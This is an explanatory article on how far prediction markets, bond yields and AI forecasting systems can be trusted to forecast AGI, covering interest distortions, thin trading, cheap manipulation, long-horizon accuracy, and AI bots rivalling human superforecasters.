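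Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest, as Kalshi has done on open positions and Polymarket has done on some long-dated markets. If an exchange pays 4% a year when a safe account pays 5%, the range for the 60% event shrinks to roughly 55% to 64%. This rate may not attract people who expect rapid AI progress, because they may expect AI stocks to return much more. Someone who expects 15% a year elsewhere should pay no more than about 22 cents for a YES share that earns 4%, even if she is sure the probability is 60%.

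Contracts on AGI have a further problem, because AGI could change the value of money. Suppose traders think a dollar will be worth half as much to them if AGI arrives, perhaps because they would be rich anyway. YES then pays in less valuable dollars than NO. Even with no interest at all, traders who believe in a 60% chance would settle at a price of

(0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40) = 43%.

The price would be 17 points below what every trader believed. If they expected money to matter more after AGI, for example because they feared losing their jobs, the price would be above what they believed.

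### How much people trade

Far less money goes into AI markets than into the largest election markets, and the biggest AI markets are mostly about company events. For example, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* gives the trading volume of a market on when Anthropic will go public.

| Market | Amount traded |
|---|---|
| Polymarket: winner of the 2024 US presidential election | About $3.7 billion |
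| Polymarket: timing of Anthropic's share listing | $6 million by 28 October 2026 |
| Polymarket: value of Anthropic when it lists | $319,365 by 4 November 2026 |
| Manifold: METR doubling time in 2026 | About 41,000 mana by March 2026 |

The election market had about 600 times as much trading as the market on when Anthropic would list. The Manifold market had only 63 traders, and some of the site's other AI markets had fewer than 20.

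Thin trading leaves gaps between buying and selling prices. On 4 November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 7% chance of a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A YES share cost 11.1 cents and a NO share 96.8 cents, so buying both cost almost $1.08 for a payout of $1. Someone who put the chance at 10% would expect to lose money by buying YES, and someone who put it at 4% would expect to lose money by buying NO. The displayed 7% was therefore compatible with traders agreeing on any probability between about 3% and 11%.

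Traders also earn little by correcting prices in a small market. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander writes that finding a wrong price and working out the right one can each take several hours, and that the trader may then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price is corrected. A trader who spends $3,000 moving a price from 50 cents to its correct level of 55 pays about 52.5 cents per share on average, for an expected profit of about $140.

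This also makes manipulation cheap. If a market uses Manifold's simple formula, with 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares in the pool, and the true probability is 50%, someone who wants an AI milestone to look closer than it is can push the price to 60% by spending about 225 mana. They receive 408 shares with an expected value of 204 mana, so they lose about 21 mana on average.

Manipulation attracts people who profit by reversing it, but the profit from pushing this price all the way back to 50% is the same 21 mana. In a pool a thousand times as large, it would be about 21,000 mana, which would give many more people a reason to check the price. A sudden jump in a market with 18 traders therefore deserves much less trust than the same jump in a national election market.

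A small market can be accurate, since one well-informed person can be enough to set the right price. On Manifold, political markets did only a little better than AI markets, and the difference could be due to the questions rather than the amount of trading.

### What the contract measures

A market price can accurately forecast how a contract will settle and still be a poor measure of AI progress. Metaculus's AGI questions include tests involving a 1980s video game and a model Ferrari, and the settlement of Manifold's horizon markets depends on how a judge treats METR's new tasks. The larger real-money markets measure capability even less directly. For example, Anthropic's value at its listing depends on its revenue, its competitors and investors' demand for shares, as well as on what its models can do.

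Narrow contracts give traders something definite to price, which a vague question about "AI progress" would not, and several of them together can cover more of what people care about. But readers have to combine the prices on their own, and errors in related markets tend to go in the same direction.

Officials often need to know whether a particular policy would change the chance of an event. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% forecast doesn't show this, and they recommend asking conditional questions. For example, traders could bet on how long AI's time horizon will be if a country passes a strict AI law, and the market would refund all bets if the law doesn't pass.

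A government is more likely to pass a strict law after alarming progress, so traders might correctly forecast longer horizons if the law passes than if it doesn't. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the law speeds up AI, when rapid progress had instead led to the law. Traders can only settle bets on what happens, and nobody can observe what would have happened in the same circumstances without the law.

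### From short questions to long ones

Good forecasters keep some of their advantage over periods of up to a year. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters were 60 days in advance. AGI forecasts cover much longer periods, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risks.

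Researchers can't test a forecast directly until the period it covers has passed. Metaculus opened its two AGI questions in 2020, so they can't check a ten-year forecast from either one before 2030. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but those forecasts were not about AI, made by AI, or priced by a market. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

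If the price of a 2035 contract moves sensibly each time a shorter question resolves, that is some evidence that traders are reasoning well about the long term. But it only tests whether they respond consistently to news. It doesn't test their assumptions about how capability relates to AGI's arrival, such as how long a time horizon AGI needs, which nobody knows, according to what the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote in August.

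AI also seems unusually hard to predict, even for people who forecast other things well. Earlier in 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Scott Alexander counts this among a series of forecasts that were too low. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think the forecasters' methods are flawed. They think the misses since 2022 amount to one large error, because AI's abilities tend to improve together, and that good forecasters sometimes make large errors.

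Others suspect that the forecasting method caused the misses. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly, which works badly if a theory, such as the regular improvement of AI with more computing power, predicts something without precedent. If the method is at fault, prices set by the same kind of reasoning will probably stay too low, whereas raising every AI forecast would be a mistake if the misses were one correlated error.

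### What long-term interest rates imply

The bond market avoids some of these problems because it is enormous and professionals trade in it all day. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon, by which they meant AI that either causes explosive economic growth or kills everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

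A standard formula from economics, the Ramsey rule with an added term for catastrophe, summarizes the argument:

real interest rate = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and δ is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that makes savings useless. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1, g = 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%.

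Investors are uncertain, so the expected effect is smaller. Suppose a bond pays out in T years and investors put a probability p on transformative AI arriving before then. Suppose also that if it arrives, the payment would be worth almost nothing to them because they would be either very rich or dead. The bond then loses a fraction p of its value, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − p)/T.

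| Probability before the bond pays | Extra yield on a 10-year bond | Extra yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5% when Chow and his co-authors published their argument to about 2.6% by mid-2025. Even if AI had caused the whole rise, the increase would correspond to only about a 28% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. Government borrowing and central-bank policy probably caused much of it, so investors' implied probability was likely lower.

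Chow and his co-authors compared countries and found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. But these are differences of a few percentage points between ordinary economies, and nobody has observed how rates behave when people expect growth of 20% or 30% a year.

In another test, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi reported in 2025 that long-term US yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes were less likely. Yields should have risen if each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer. But the sample covers few releases, and yields could also have fallen because investors had expected better models.

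The simplest reply from people who expect AGI soon is that investors haven't thought about it enough. Someone who believes this can bet on higher interest rates, for example by borrowing long-term at a fixed rate. But the bet pays off in time to be useful only if other investors change their minds well before transformative AI arrives. It can lose money for years before they do, so even a large market may correct this error slowly.

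A stronger reply is that AGI might not cause explosive growth. A system could meet Metaculus's criteria in 2032 while regulation, slow adoption and energy shortages kept growth near normal for a decade. Low interest rates would then be correct and consistent with the Metaculus date. The prospect of AGI could also push rates down if most of the gains go to a few owners, because workers who fear for their jobs may save more.

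Low long-term rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors as a whole don't expect an economic explosion soon, but weak evidence about what AI systems will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues consider companies' investment in AI a more direct signal, because those investors have much to lose. CNA reports that Anthropic's listing could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Such a value implies very large expected profits, but a company can earn those without AGI. Companies may also invest heavily because they fear falling behind.

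### When AI systems do the forecasting

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict building data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

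While the tournament was running, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning it. But luck plays a large part in a season of about 50 questions. A bot built by the startup Preseen came third in the spring tournament but was about 40th partway through the summer one. Having three bots in the top five is better evidence that AI systems now compete with the best entrants than having one winner, though those entrants aren't necessarily the world's best human forecasters.

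ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares the two on a much larger set of questions. It draws some automatically from data such as economic statistics and takes others from forecasting platforms. Because people and AI systems have answered different questions, it adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. In July 2026, the institute's analysis suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters. In February, the median superforecaster on its LEAP panel had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

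Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much such a result would mean. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects objections from members of the LEAP panel. The human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, so the comparison depends heavily on the adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to numbers helps more than judgement. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, which gives AI many chances to pass the mark by luck. If 20 equally good systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%.

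The company has a commercial interest in the answer, and its figures probably predate the July analysis. Those figures show superforecasters ahead overall. On questions from prediction markets, the best AI system's error was almost 50% larger than the superforecasters'. The July analysis supersedes that finding, but the objections to the benchmark's design still apply.

Neither contest has tested forecasts over many years. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's longer-range questions are still open. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting startup Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting over periods of years. His opinion is some evidence because it goes against his employer's interest, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check it.

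Researchers can test an AI's forecasts without waiting for new events by giving it only old information and having it forecast events that have already happened. Startups use this method to improve their systems. It works only if the model didn't learn the outcomes during training, so a fair test of 20-year forecasts would require a model that knows nothing about the past 20 years.

The clearest change in prediction markets is that pricing errors have become easier to correct. A bot can search hundreds of markets a week, including those too small to be worth a person's time. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months and told Scott Alexander that his AI had already taken most of the easy money there. As such bots spread, prices on questions that resolve soon should become more accurate.

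Bots won't correct the price of a ten-year contract, because a bot's owner gives up the same 5% interest as anyone else and the bot has no inside information about AI companies. But readers may not need the contract, because they can ask an AI forecaster directly. Scott Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute forecast from the startup FutureSearch on whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecast was 7%, compared with 8.8% from Preseen's system and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster.

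Agreement between AI forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because many AI forecasters use the same few language models and read the same websites. It is weakest on questions about AI, where AI and human forecasts have both been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts told Alexander that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow. Asking for a forecast conditional on superintelligence arriving by 2030 might work better, but in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.
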